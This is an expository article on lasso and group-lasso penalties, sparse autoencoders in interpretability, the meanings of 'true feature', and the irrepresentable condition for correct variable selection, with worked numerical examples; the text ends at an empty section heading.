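# Structured sparsity penalties and the recovery of true features in neural networks

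## Sparse regression, dictionary learning and what counts as a true feature

A sparsity penalty is a term added to a fitting problem so that the solution explains the data with few active parts. A structured sparsity penalty keeps or removes whole groups of related parts at once. Statisticians developed these penalties for tasks such as finding the few genes that predict a disease among the thousands that a laboratory can measure. More recently, researchers in mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to work out what a neural network computes from its internal numbers) have used similar penalties to break a network's internal states into pieces that a person can understand. Both groups hope that the parts they keep are the genes that matter or the concepts that the network really represents.

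Sparse regression and dictionary learning share most of their mathematics, but they differ in where the candidates come from. In sparse regression, a statistician starts with a list of candidate variables and wants to know which belong in the model. An interpretability researcher usually has no such list and has to learn the candidates from the same data, which is dictionary learning.

### Regression: the candidates are on the table

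The basic tool is the lasso, which Robert Tibshirani proposed in 1996. In the notation of Bach, Mairal and colleagues (2011), in *Structured sparsity through convex optimization*, it solves

$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{2n}\|y-Xw\|_2^2+\lambda\|w\|_1 .$$

Here $y$ is the column of $n$ observed outcomes, $X$ is a table with one row per observation and one column per candidate variable, and $w$ holds one coefficient per variable. The first term is half the average squared error of the predictions. The second is the sum of the absolute coefficients, $\|w\|_1=\sum_j|w_j|$, multiplied by a number $\lambda\ge 0$ that sets the strength of the penalty.

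The lasso penalty makes many coefficients exactly zero, as the case of one standardised variable shows. Let $z$ be the coefficient that ordinary least squares would give. The lasso then minimises $\tfrac12(z-w)^2+\lambda|w|$. Moving $w$ from zero towards $z$ initially lowers the error by $|z|$ per unit and raises the penalty by $\lambda$ per unit. If $|z|\le\lambda$, the move never lowers the total, so $w$ stays at zero. If $|z|$ is larger, the lasso returns $z$ moved towards zero by $\lambda$. A squared penalty has zero slope at $w=0$, so a small first step adds almost no penalty, and the coefficient shrinks but stays nonzero.

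The penalty $|w|$ can make coefficients exactly zero because it has a sharp corner at zero. With two variables, the coefficient pairs whose absolute values sum to at most a fixed amount form a diamond with its corners on the axes. The contours of the squared error often touch the diamond first at a corner, where one coefficient is zero. A round region has no corners and, as Tibshirani remarked in a passage quoted in *Geometry of Sparsity-Inducing Norms* (2025), zeros rarely result.

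The group lasso moves the corner from single coefficients to groups. Huang, Breheny and Ma (2012), in *A Selective Review of Group Selection in High-Dimensional Models*, give two typical reasons for wanting this: a categorical variable enters a regression as several indicator columns that make sense only together, and genes in one biological pathway form a natural unit. With $J$ groups, and the columns inside each group rescaled so that they are uncorrelated, the problem is

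$$\min_{\beta}\ \frac{1}{2n}\Big\|y-\sum_{j=1}^{J}X_j\beta_j\Big\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sqrt{d_j}\,\|\beta_j\|_2 ,$$

where $X_j$ holds the $d_j$ columns of group $j$, $\beta_j$ holds their coefficients, and $\|\beta_j\|_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean length of that coefficient vector. The factor $\sqrt{d_j}$ adjusts for size, so that large groups do not swamp small ones. When every group has one member, the formula reduces to the lasso.

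The Euclidean length of a group's coefficients is smooth except where they are all zero, so the penalty does not hold one coefficient at zero while others in the group are nonzero. If the groups are uncorrelated, and ignoring the size factor, the solution for a group with least-squares estimate $z$ is $(1-\lambda/\|z\|_2)_+\,z$, where the subscript plus sign means that negative values are replaced with zero. For example, let $z=(0.6,\,0.8)$, which has length 1, and $\lambda=0.7$. The group lasso returns $(0.18,\,0.24)$, a shorter vector in the same direction, while the lasso returns $(0,\,0.1)$. Once $\lambda$ reaches 1, the group lasso sets both coefficients to zero. Bach and colleagues also describe penalties with overlapping groups, which can encode richer structure, such as a tree in which a variable may enter the model only if all its ancestors do.

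### Dictionary learning: the candidates are unknown too

Signal processing has an equation that matches the lasso symbol for symbol. An engineer has a signal $x$ and a dictionary $D$, whose columns are directions called atoms, and looks for a short list of atoms that add up to roughly $x$, by minimising $\tfrac12\|x-D\alpha\|_2^2+\lambda\|\alpha\|_1$ over the coefficients $\alpha$. The signal has taken the place of the outcomes, and the atoms the place of the candidate variables. Dictionary learning treats $D$ as unknown as well, and fits it to many signals $x_1,\dots,x_n$ at once:

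$$\min_{D,\ \alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\tfrac12\|x_i-D\alpha_i\|_2^2+\lambda\|\alpha_i\|_1\Big],\qquad\text{each atom of length at most }1 .$$

If $D$ is fixed, this problem reduces to $n$ separate lassos. Optimizing $D$ and the codes together makes it nonconvex, and two runs from different starting points can settle on different dictionaries. In a regression on medical records, variable 17 is blood pressure whatever the algorithm does, but the meaning of atom 17 in a learned dictionary depends on the fit. Dictionary learning therefore raises a question that doesn't arise in regression with named variables, which is whether the data determine the dictionary, up to changes such as reordering its atoms.

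In a neural network, the signals are activations, the lists of numbers that a layer computes for an input such as a token (a word or piece of a word). Many interpretability studies use the residual stream, the running list of numbers that successive layers of a language model read from and add to. The case for applying dictionary learning to activations rests on two hypotheses. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and an activation is approximately the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than the space has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular.

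*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. A tiny network was trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and discarded the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the points of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a cosine similarity of about 0.31, so each feature interferes with the readings of its neighbours, but this does little harm because two features rarely occur together. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so high-dimensional spaces have room for far more features.

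The standard tool for undoing superposition is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. In the version of Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who applied it to Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, an activation $x$ passes through

$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i\cdot x+b_i\big),\qquad \hat x=b+\sum_{i=1}^{F}f_i(x)\,d_i ,$$

and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{F}f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|_2\Big].$$

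The $F$ numbers $f_i(x)$ are the latents, which many papers call "features". The vectors $w_i$ and numbers $b_i$ form the encoder, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The $d_i$ are the atoms of the learned dictionary, $b$ is a constant offset, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over activations. Without the factor $\|d_i\|_2$, the SAE could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction by doubling an atom and halving its latent. The penalty and the ReLU together produce exact zeros. The penalty per unit of activity stays the same down to zero, so training pushes the encoder to keep a latent's input negative wherever the latent would contribute too little to offset the penalty, and the ReLU turns that input into zero.

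An SAE also differs from dictionary learning proper by estimating the coefficients for each activation with a single pass through the encoder instead of solving a lasso. This takes much less computation, but the estimate can be wrong even when the dictionary is right. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents. Their L0, the average number of latents active per token, was below 300, and their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations.

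Several methods keep L0 low. The L1 penalty described above grows with the total activity of the latents, so it also shrinks the ones that should be active. TopK keeps the $K$ largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets the latent to zero when it falls below that threshold.

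Some researchers question whether these methods are necessary. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. It estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study of a related model, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on every pass and raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, though they also found some neurons that do have unrelated roles. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that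 a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same moment in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

If these findings hold up widely, part of the problem becomes closer to regression, because a network's neurons provide a list of candidates before anyone fits a model. The findings leave the problem open for the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own, so no direction there is a better starting point than any other.

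### Four goals that come apart

Bach and colleagues assume that a true sparse vector $w^*$ produced the data and distinguish three standards for judging an estimate $\hat w$. The first is prediction, which requires $X\hat w$ to be close to $Xw^*$. The second is coefficient accuracy, which requires $\hat w$ to be close to $w^*$. The third is support recovery, which requires exactly the right variables to have nonzero coefficients. A fit that puts 0.01 on an irrelevant variable has the wrong support, even if its coefficients are very accurate. A lasso can also find the right variables but estimate their coefficients poorly, for example by shrinking them all by a third. Huang and colleagues report that the group lasso does very well on prediction and coefficient error, but that its selection of groups depends on the irrepresentable condition, which limits how well the active variables can predict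 the inactive ones.

Work on neural networks adds a fourth goal, causal faithfulness, which means that the pieces of a decomposition should be quantities that the network's later computation depends on. The SAE loss does not reward this because, as *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) points out, it is computed from one layer's activations alone, without reference to the layers that produce or use them. Two networks with identical activations at one layer would get the same SAE even if their later computation were entirely different.

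An SAE can reconstruct activations well and still fail at support recovery, as in this small example adapted from *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* (Till, 2024). Suppose a layer represents two features along perpendicular unit vectors $e_1$ and $e_2$. Each input contains one or both features, always at strength 1, so the only activations are $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_1+e_2$. An SAE with the atoms $e_1$ and $e_2$ can rebuild all three, and incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$ when both features are present. If the SAE also has a third latent with the atom $(e_1+e_2)/\sqrt2$, it can rebuild the joint activation with that latent alone, at strength $\sqrt2$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Reconstruction is just as good, and both L0 and the total loss are lower.

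However, the support is now wrong, because the latents for feature 1 and feature 2 are both inactive whenever the two features occur together, and anyone who reads them as detectors will conclude that neither feature is present. The encoder can easily produce this pattern. Latent 1 computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, latent 2 computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$, and the joint latent computes $\sqrt2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$.

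Till also considers a layer with a third, rarer feature and an SAE with only three latents. Suppose feature 3 has a direction perpendicular to the other two and always occurs alone at strength 1. In the SAE loss above, with $\lambda=0.2$ and no offset $b$, a dictionary that uses its last latent for the joint direction, leaving none for feature 3, has a lower loss than one with a latent for each feature once features 1 and 2 occur together more than about 7.6 times as often as feature 3 occurs. In this version reconstruction does get worse, but only on the rare inputs with feature 3, so the average error over all inputs rises only slightly.

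### Three meanings of "true feature"

The example assumed that features 1 and 2 were the true features and the combination was not. Outside a toy problem, that assumption requires a definition of "true feature", and at least three are in use.

A true feature may be a generating factor of the data, one of the separate things that vary in the world or the text and together produce the input. Experiments with planted features can test directly whether a method recovers these factors, because the experimenter knows what they are. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in their synthetic data. The true features of natural text are unknown, and *Sparse Transformer* (2026) notes that without knowing them nobody can verify whether a latent is a genuine feature or an artefact of reconstruction. The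 value of the synthetic evidence therefore depends on how closely the planted data resemble a real network's activations.

Another view is that a true feature is a direction the network uses. This is closer to what a safety researcher needs, since a concept can be present in the data without affecting the model's decisions. It also allows for features that no person has a word for. Elhage and colleagues decline to define features as human-understandable concepts for this reason, giving the example of a chemical structure that a protein-folding model might discover before any human does. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* goes further, requiring features to be a property of the model's weights and recognisable without the full dataset. By this standard, the joint latent in the example could be a true feature. If a neuron in the next layer responded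 only when features 1 and 2 occurred together, the network would be computing with their combination.

Evidence about whether a network uses a feature comes from the weights and from interventions, in which a researcher changes an activation and observes the output. Interventions can mislead, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) show in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* with a layer of three numbers $(h_1,h_2,h_3)$ and the output $h_2+h_3$. Input A gives $(2,0,1)$ and input B gives $(0,0,0)$, so the outputs are 1 and 0. The network ignores $h_1$, and $h_2$ is always zero in normal operation, so only $h_3$ affects the output. If a researcher copies A's component along the direction $(1,1,0)$ into B, the layer becomes $(1,1,0)$ and the output becomes 1, as for A, although $h_3$ is still 0. The edit caused the change in output, but through a route that the unmodified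 network does not use. Templeton and colleagues, who steered Claude's behaviour by turning latents up and down, acknowledged that they lacked rigorous methods for judging whether the latents captured the model's computation.

Finally, some researchers treat a feature as true if every refit finds it, a test anyone can run by training the SAE again and comparing the results. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B from different random starting points, shared only 30% of their latents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, also doubt that SAEs find a unique and complete list of atomic units. Disagreement between refits is good evidence that the data and the penalty do not determine a unique solution, but agreement is weaker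 evidence that a feature is true, because refits with the same loss function share its biases. The joint latent in the example lowers the loss, so a well-trained SAE with three latents would find it every time.

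## When the group lasso selects the correct groups

The lasso can select the wrong variables even when all the relevant ones are among the candidates, and unlimited data may not correct the error. Whether it selects the right ones depends on the irrepresentable condition, which concerns how the active variables (those with nonzero true coefficients) relate to the inactive ones. Zhao and Yu (2006) named the condition in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, and Bach (2007) derived its counterpart for groups in *Consistency of the Group Lasso and Multiple Kernel Learning*. Both conditions follow from the equations that hold at the minimum of the penalised problem.

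### From the optimality equations to the condition

Let $\hat w$ be the lasso solution for centred variables, and let $c_j=\frac1n x_j^\top(y-X\hat w)$ be the covariance between variable $j$ and the residual, the part of the outcome that the fit leaves unexplained. A small increase in $w_j$ lowers the error term at the rate $c_j$, while the penalty changes at the rate $\lambda$. At the minimum no small change can lower the total, so

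$$c_j=\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat w_j)\ \text{ if }\hat w_j\neq0,\qquad |c_j|\le\lambda\ \text{ if }\hat w_j=0 .$$

Every selected variable therefore keeps a covariance of size exactly $\lambda$ with the residual. The lasso's shrinkage leaves some of what these variables could explain in the residual, so an inactive variable that resembles them will also covary with it. If that covariance exceeds $\lambda$ in size, the inactive variable's coefficient cannot stay at zero.

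To turn this into a formula, suppose that there is enough data to ignore noise. Let $S$ be the set of active variables, $w^*$ the true coefficients and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the variables, with $\Sigma_{SS}$ its block for the active ones. Suppose also that the lasso has selected exactly $S$, with the correct signs. The equations for the selected variables then read $\Sigma_{SS}(w^*_S-\hat w_S)=\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(w^*_S)$, which gives the shrinkage:

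$$w^*_S-\hat w_S=\lambda\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(w^*_S).$$

An inactive variable $k$ has covariance $\Sigma_{kS}(w^*_S-\hat w_S)$ with the residual. Substituting the shrinkage and requiring the result to be at most $\lambda$ in size puts a factor of $\lambda$ on both sides. It cancels, leaving

$$\big|\Sigma_{kS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(w^*_S)\big|\le1 .$$

The numbers in $\Sigma_{kS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}$ are the coefficients from an ordinary regression of variable $k$ on the active variables. The condition multiplies each one by the sign of the corresponding true coefficient, adds the results, and compares the absolute value of the sum with 1. If the signs are unknown, a safe version adds the absolute values of the regression coefficients instead.

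Noise makes a total of exactly 1 unsafe, so the theorems require a total strictly below 1. For a fixed set of variables and a growing sample, Zhao and Yu proved that if every inactive variable's total stays below 1 by a fixed margin, the lasso with a penalty chosen in advance finds the correct zeros and signs with probability approaching 1. They also proved that if some inactive variable's total is 1 or more however large the sample, this probability does not approach 1, even if the analyst picks the penalty after seeing the data. *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error*, a 2026 paper, still describes the condition as sufficient and essentially necessary for the lasso to select only active variables. Gauraha and Parui (2016) point out in *Constraints and Conditions* that the condition protects only against false positives. To avoid missing an active variable, the lasso also needs that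 variable's true coefficient to be large enough to survive the shrinkage.

### Three variables and a wrong answer

Let $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ each have variance 1. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are uncorrelated, and $X_3$ has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. The outcome is $X_1+X_2$ plus independent noise, so the true coefficients are 1, 1 and 0. A regression of $X_3$ on the other two gives each a coefficient of 0.6. Both true signs are positive, so these two coefficients sum to 1.2 and the condition fails.

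The population problem, which replaces sample averages with exact ones, shows what the lasso does with infinite data:

$$\min_w\ \tfrac12(w-w^*)^\top\Sigma\,(w-w^*)+\lambda\|w\|_1 .$$

The covariances of the three variables with the outcome are 1, 1 and 1.2. $X_3$ has the largest because it is correlated with both true variables, so it enters first as the penalty falls, at $\lambda=1.2$. While it is alone in the model, its coefficient is $1.2-\lambda$. The covariance of $X_1$ with the residual is then $1-0.6(1.2-\lambda)=0.28+0.6\lambda$, and the same holds for $X_2$. This covariance stays below $\lambda$ until $\lambda$ drops to 0.7, when both true variables enter.

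| Penalty | Coefficients of $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Coefficient of $X_3$ | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 or more | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| from 0.7 to 1.2 | 0 | $1.2-\lambda$ | $X_3$ only |
| between 0 and 0.7 | $1-\tfrac{10}{7}\lambda$ | $\tfrac57\lambda$ | all three |

No penalty strength selects the true pair. The sparsest nonempty model contains only the irrelevant variable, so every selection decision is wrong.

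The lasso keeps $X_3$ even at small penalties because including it lowers the penalty by more than it raises the error. In the fit that uses only $X_1$ and $X_2$, each has coefficient $1-\lambda$. Giving $X_3$ a small coefficient $\varepsilon$ and reducing the other two by $0.6\varepsilon$ each adds $\varepsilon$ to the sum of the coefficients and removes $1.2\varepsilon$, so the penalty falls by $0.2\lambda\varepsilon$. The error rises by only $0.14\varepsilon^2$, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ together already account for 72% of the variance of $X_3$. However small $\lambda$ is, the fall in the penalty exceeds the rise in the error when $\varepsilon$ is small enough, and the total is lowest at $\varepsilon=\tfrac57\lambda$, the value in the table. Zhao and Yu explain the failure similarly, saying that the lasso shrinks the true coefficients too heavily and selects correlated irrelevant variables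 to compensate.

Reversing the sign of one true coefficient removes the problem, even though the correlations among the variables stay the same. If the true coefficients are 1 and $-1$, the total is $0.6-0.6=0$. $X_3$ is then uncorrelated with the outcome, and the lasso selects exactly $X_1$ and $X_2$ for every positive penalty below 1. Zhao and Yu ran a similar comparison with 1,000 observations and a third variable built as $\tfrac23X_1+\tfrac23X_2$ plus noise. With true coefficients of 2 and 3, where the total is 4/3, the lasso selected the irrelevant variable first and never dropped it. With $-2$ and 3, a suitable penalty set the irrelevant variable's coefficient to zero.

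Correlation between the active variables can also help. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ also had a correlation of 0.6 with each other, the regression of $X_3$ on them would give coefficients of 0.375 each, for a total of 0.75. The lasso would then succeed even though the variables were more correlated overall.

### Why more data does not help

Reducing noise with a larger sample does not help, because the condition does not depend on noise. The shrinkage of the true coefficients and the threshold for selecting $X_3$ are both proportional to $\lambda$, so lowering $\lambda$ leaves their ratio at 1.2. Setting $\lambda$ to zero removes both, and chance correlations then give every variable a nonzero coefficient.

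The remaining case is a penalty small enough to be comparable to the estimation noise, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. For penalties of the form $\lambda_0/\sqrt n$, Bach derived the limiting probability of selecting the correct pattern. For the three variables, his formula gives at most about 41% for any $\lambda_0$. At this scale, the lasso succeeds only when the noise happens to push $X_3$ in the right direction. Even someone who knew the correct pattern and picked the best penalty for each dataset would succeed only half the time in the limit, because the noise pushes $X_3$ in the wrong direction the other half.

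Predictions can be excellent even when the group lasso wrongly selects $X_3$. At $\lambda=0.1$, the population coefficients are about 0.86, 0.86 and 0.07. The difference between the resulting predictions and $X_1+X_2$ has variance 0.021, about 1% of the variance of $X_1+X_2$, so testing the model on held-out data would reveal almost nothing wrong. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the coefficients converge to their true values, but the coefficient of $X_3$ remains nonzero throughout.

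The theory of prediction and estimation therefore uses weaker assumptions. A common one is the compatibility condition, which roughly requires that coefficient errors of the kind the lasso makes must noticeably change the predictions. *The Group Square-Root Lasso* (2013), on a variant of the group lasso, notes that the group irrepresentable condition implies compatibility and so is more restrictive. Prediction is possible even when the variables are highly correlated.

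Gauraha and Parui give an example that shows how the two requirements differ. Four active variables are uncorrelated with one another, and an inactive fifth has the same correlation $\rho$ with each. The irrepresentable total is $4\rho$ when the true signs agree, so selection needs $\rho$ below 1/4. The covariance matrix is invertible for $\rho$ below 1/2, which is enough for compatibility. When $\rho$ is between 1/4 and 1/2, the lasso can therefore estimate the coefficients consistently while failing to select the right variables. At $\rho=0.3$ the total is 1.2, as in the three-variable example, although each correlation with the inactive variable is half as strong.

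Huang and colleagues cite a result by Leng, Lin and Wahba that the lasso does not select variables consistently when the analyst picks the penalty that minimises prediction error, and they expect the group lasso to behave similarly. The selection theorems need a penalty large enough to outweigh the noise, and the shrinkage this causes makes predictions less accurate.

### The condition for groups

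Bach assumes that the analyst knows the groups, that their number stays fixed as the sample grows, and that the observations are independent draws from one distribution. Bach also assumes that the variables and the outcome have finite fourth moments, which rules out extremely heavy tails, and that the covariance matrix of the variables is invertible, so no variable is an exact linear combination of the others. The last assumption is that the best linear prediction leaves at least a fixed positive amount of variance unexplained, whatever the values of the variables. The outcome need not be a linear function of the variables. The "true" coefficients $w^*$ are those of the best linear predictor, and a group is active if its part of $w^*$ is nonzero.

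Let $a_j$ be the weight on group $j$ in the penalty $\lambda\sum_j a_j\|w_j\|_2$. The optimality equations look much as before, with directions in place of signs. Let $c_j$ now be the vector of covariances between the members of group $j$ and the residual. Then

$$c_j=\lambda a_j\frac{\hat w_j}{\|\hat w_j\|_2}\ \text{ if }\hat w_j\neq0,\qquad \|c_j\|_2\le\lambda a_j\ \text{ if }\hat w_j=0 .$$

When a group is selected, the vector of covariances between its features and the residual has length $\lambda a_j$ and points in the same direction as the group's coefficients. A group stays unselected as long as its covariance vector is no longer than $\lambda a_j$.

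Bach's proof starts with a fit that uses only the active groups. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the coefficients of this restricted fit converge to $w^*$, with a shrinkage proportional to $\lambda$. The proof then checks whether the restricted fit, with zeros added for the inactive groups, also solves the full problem. It does if no inactive group has too long a covariance vector with the residual. The penalty cancels again, and the strict condition is

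$$\max_{i\notin S}\ \frac1{a_i}\Big\|\Sigma_{iS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,g\Big\|_2<1,\qquad g_j=a_j\frac{w_j^*}{\|w_j^*\|_2}\ \text{ for each active group } j,$$

where $S$ is now the set of active groups and $g$ stacks the vectors $g_j$. With one variable per group and equal weights, $g$ is the list of signs and the formula is the lasso's condition.

Theorem 2 of Bach's paper states that if the strict condition holds, and $\lambda_n\to0$ while $\lambda_n\sqrt n\to\infty$, then the estimated coefficients converge to $w^*$ and the probability of selecting exactly the active groups tends to 1. The penalty must vanish so that shrinkage disappears in the limit, but it must vanish more slowly than the noise. Theorem 3 states that the weak condition, which replaces "less than 1" with "at most 1", must hold if any sequence of penalties, even one that depends on the data, gives both the correct coefficients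 and the correct groups in the limit. Bach calls the result "rather disappointing" for the group lasso as a practical method of selecting groups.

Grouping can change the result in the earlier example. We add a fourth variable with true coefficient 0 and make $\{X_1,X_2\}$ one group and $\{X_3,X_4\}$ the other, with equal weights. The direction of the active coefficients is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, or about $(0.71,\,0.71)$. We first assume that $X_4$ is independent of everything else. The vector for the inactive group is then $(0.6\times0.71+0.6\times0.71,\ 0)=(0.85,\,0)$. Its length, 0.85, is below 1, so the strict condition holds. In the population problem, the group lasso selects the correct group for every positive penalty below $\sqrt2$. The ordinary lasso still fails on the same four variables because the corresponding value in its condition is 1.2, which is above 1.

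The results differ because the two penalties measure the true coefficients differently. The lasso adds their absolute values, so taking $0.6\varepsilon$ from the coefficients of both $X_1$ and $X_2$ reduces its penalty by $1.2\varepsilon$. The group lasso uses the length of the pair, which the same change shortens by only $0.85\varepsilon$. Replacing what was removed with $\varepsilon$ of $X_3$ therefore lowers the lasso penalty but raises the group lasso penalty.

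Now let $X_4$, like $X_3$, have a correlation of 0.6 with both $X_1$ and $X_2$. The vector becomes $(0.85,\,0.85)$, which has length 1.2, and the group lasso fails. For example, suppose $X_3$ and $X_4$ are each $0.6X_1+0.6X_2$ plus separate noise, so their correlation with each other is 0.72. In the population problem, the group lasso then selects only the wrong group for penalties from about 0.76 to 1.70, and both groups for smaller penalties.

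For the group lasso, the relative sizes of the coefficients matter as well as their signs. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ had coefficients of 1 and 0.1, the value in the second case would drop from 1.2 to 0.93 and the group lasso would succeed. The lasso's total would stay at 1.2, because both coefficients would still be positive.

The scaling of the variables also matters. Bach's penalty acts on the coefficients of the variables as given, whereas the version of the group lasso in Huang and colleagues' review first makes the columns within each group uncorrelated. This divides the 1.2 by $\sqrt{1.72}$, giving about 0.91, and the group lasso then selects the correct group. With a single active group and equal weights, this rescaling always brings the value below 1 when the covariance matrix is invertible. That is not guaranteed when several groups are active, as in the original three-variable example,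 where each variable is its own group.

### The borderline between success and failure

For the lasso, the strict condition is both necessary and sufficient under Bach's assumptions. For the group lasso, the strict condition is sufficient, but only the weak one is necessary. The two conditions differ when the value is exactly 1, and correct selection then depends on whether shrinkage can change the direction of a group's coefficient vector.

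A single coefficient has two possible directions, plus and minus. Once the lasso has the sign right, changing the coefficient's size leaves the value in the condition at exactly 1, and noise causes the lasso to select the inactive variable in a fraction of samples that doesn't vanish. A group of two coefficients has a circle of possible directions, and shrinkage usually rotates the estimate slightly away from the true one, which can move the value to either side of 1. Basu, Shojaie and Michailidis (2012), in *Network Granger Causality with Inherent Grouping Structure*, use the term "direction consistency" for the group counterpart of getting the signs right.

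A small example shows both outcomes. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ form the active group, with a correlation of 0.5 and true coefficients of 0.8 and $-0.6$. An inactive variable $Z$ with variance 1 forms its own group, and the two groups have equal weights. If $Z=0.5X_1-X_2$ plus noise, the value is $0.5\times0.8+1\times0.6=1$. At $\lambda=0.1$, the group lasso shrinks the active coefficients to about 0.65 and $-0.47$. This slightly changes their direction and lowers the value to 0.99, so the group lasso does not select $Z$. If instead $Z=1.04X_1-0.28X_2$ plus noise, the value is again 1 at the true coefficients, but the same change in direction raises it to 1.01, and the group lasso selects $Z$.

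Theorem 4 of Bach's paper generalises this with a formula for the effect of the rotation. If the effect is favourable for every inactive group whose value is exactly 1, the group lasso is consistent. The penalty must shrink more slowly than in Theorem 2, with $\lambda_n n^{1/4}\to\infty$, because the effect of the rotation is only of order $\lambda$ and must exceed the noise. An exact value of 1 is unlikely in practice, and Bach gives the theorem less practical weight than the other two. But the theorem does prove that no single inequality of this kind can determine consistency in every case for groups. *Group Lasso with Overlaps* (2011), which allows a variable to belong to several groups, also has separate necessary and sufficient conditions.

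Larger groups also relax the standard requirement that the columns of the active groups be linearly independent, which ensures that only one set of coefficients on those columns fits the data. *Super-resolved Lasso* (Poon and Peyré, 2023) shows that when groups have several members, the group lasso needs only a weaker condition: any change in the lengths of the active coefficient vectors, with their directions fixed, must change the prediction. Together with an irrepresentable condition, this guarantees that the group lasso selects the correct groups when the noise and the penalty are small. In the paper's numerical example, four observations were enough to recover four active groups of two, with eight unknown coefficients. The lasso cannot do this because the only direction it can constrain for each coefficient is its sign.

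### Correct groups with wrong coefficients

Theorem 3 concerns estimates that get both the groups and the coefficients right in the limit. Bach points out that an analyst who wants only the groups can let the penalty converge to some positive value $\lambda_0$ instead of zero. According to his Proposition 5, the group lasso then selects the correct groups in the limit if and only if the population problem with penalty $\lambda_0$ does. The coefficients remain too small however large the sample.

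A heavier penalty can make the group lasso select the correct groups even when the weak condition fails, because it rotates the active coefficients further. If we change the variable in the last example to $Z=0.5X_1-1.05X_2$ plus noise, the value becomes 1.03, so the weak condition fails and $Z$ enters at every small penalty. But for $\lambda$ between about 0.21 and 0.54, the group lasso selects $\{X_1,X_2\}$ alone. At $\lambda=0.3$ its coefficients are about 0.35 and $-0.22$, while the true ones are 0.8 and $-0.6$. For the lasso, a heavier penalty cannot correct the selection in this way as long as the signs are right, because the value stays the same.

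Bach's simulations produced the same pattern. He used four groups of two variables, and two of the groups were active. With one covariance matrix, some penalties gave the correct groups but badly estimated coefficients, and with another, no penalty gave the correct groups reliably. He then drew 10,000 random covariance matrices and coefficient vectors and fitted each on 1,000 samples. When the value was below 1, the group lasso almost always found the correct groups at some penalty with a coefficient error below 0.1. As the value rose above 1, such fits became rarer and outright failures more common.

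### How often the condition holds

Zhao and Yu tested how often the lasso's condition holds by drawing 1,000 random correlation matrices for each combination of the number of variables, $p$, and the fraction that were active. The matrices resembled the sample correlations among $p$ independent variables measured $p$ times, and all active coefficients were positive. When one variable in eight was active, the condition held in every draw with 8 variables, in 83.1% of draws with 32 and in 19.5% with 256. When half the variables were active, it held in 33.8%, 1.3% and 0% of draws, respectively.

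A separate experiment ran the lasso 1,000 times on each of 100 randomly drawn designs with 32 variables, five of them active. The condition failed in 67 of the designs. The lasso's path of solutions nearly always contained the true model when the condition's value was below about 0.8, and rarely did when it was above about 1.3. The change was steepest around 1, as the theory predicts, even though each run had only 100 observations.

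Pairwise correlations guarantee success only if they are very small. Zhao and Yu show that the lasso's condition holds for $q$ active variables if every correlation is below $1/(2q-1)$ by a fixed proportion. The limit is 1/3 for two active variables and about 0.05 for ten. *Specification LASSO and a Flexible Characteristics-Based Asset Pricing Model* (2026) reports the 5,151 pairwise correlations among 102 characteristics of firms. They average 0.008 and most are small, but one in twenty is above 0.19. For an ordinary lasso on these characteristics, the bound could not guarantee success with four or more active variables. The paper cautions that such summaries do not verify the condition, which depends on the whole correlation structure.

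An analyst also cannot compute the condition directly from the data, because it depends on the active groups and the directions of their coefficients, which the analyst is trying to find. Bach gives an upper bound that covers all directions, but computing it still requires knowing which groups are active. Small samples add correlations that do not exist in the population. Fan and Lv (2009), in *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space*, simulated 1,000 and 10,000 independent variables with only 50 observations and found that a few irrelevant variables could closely approximate a given one and even replace it in the model.

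### Thresholding least squares

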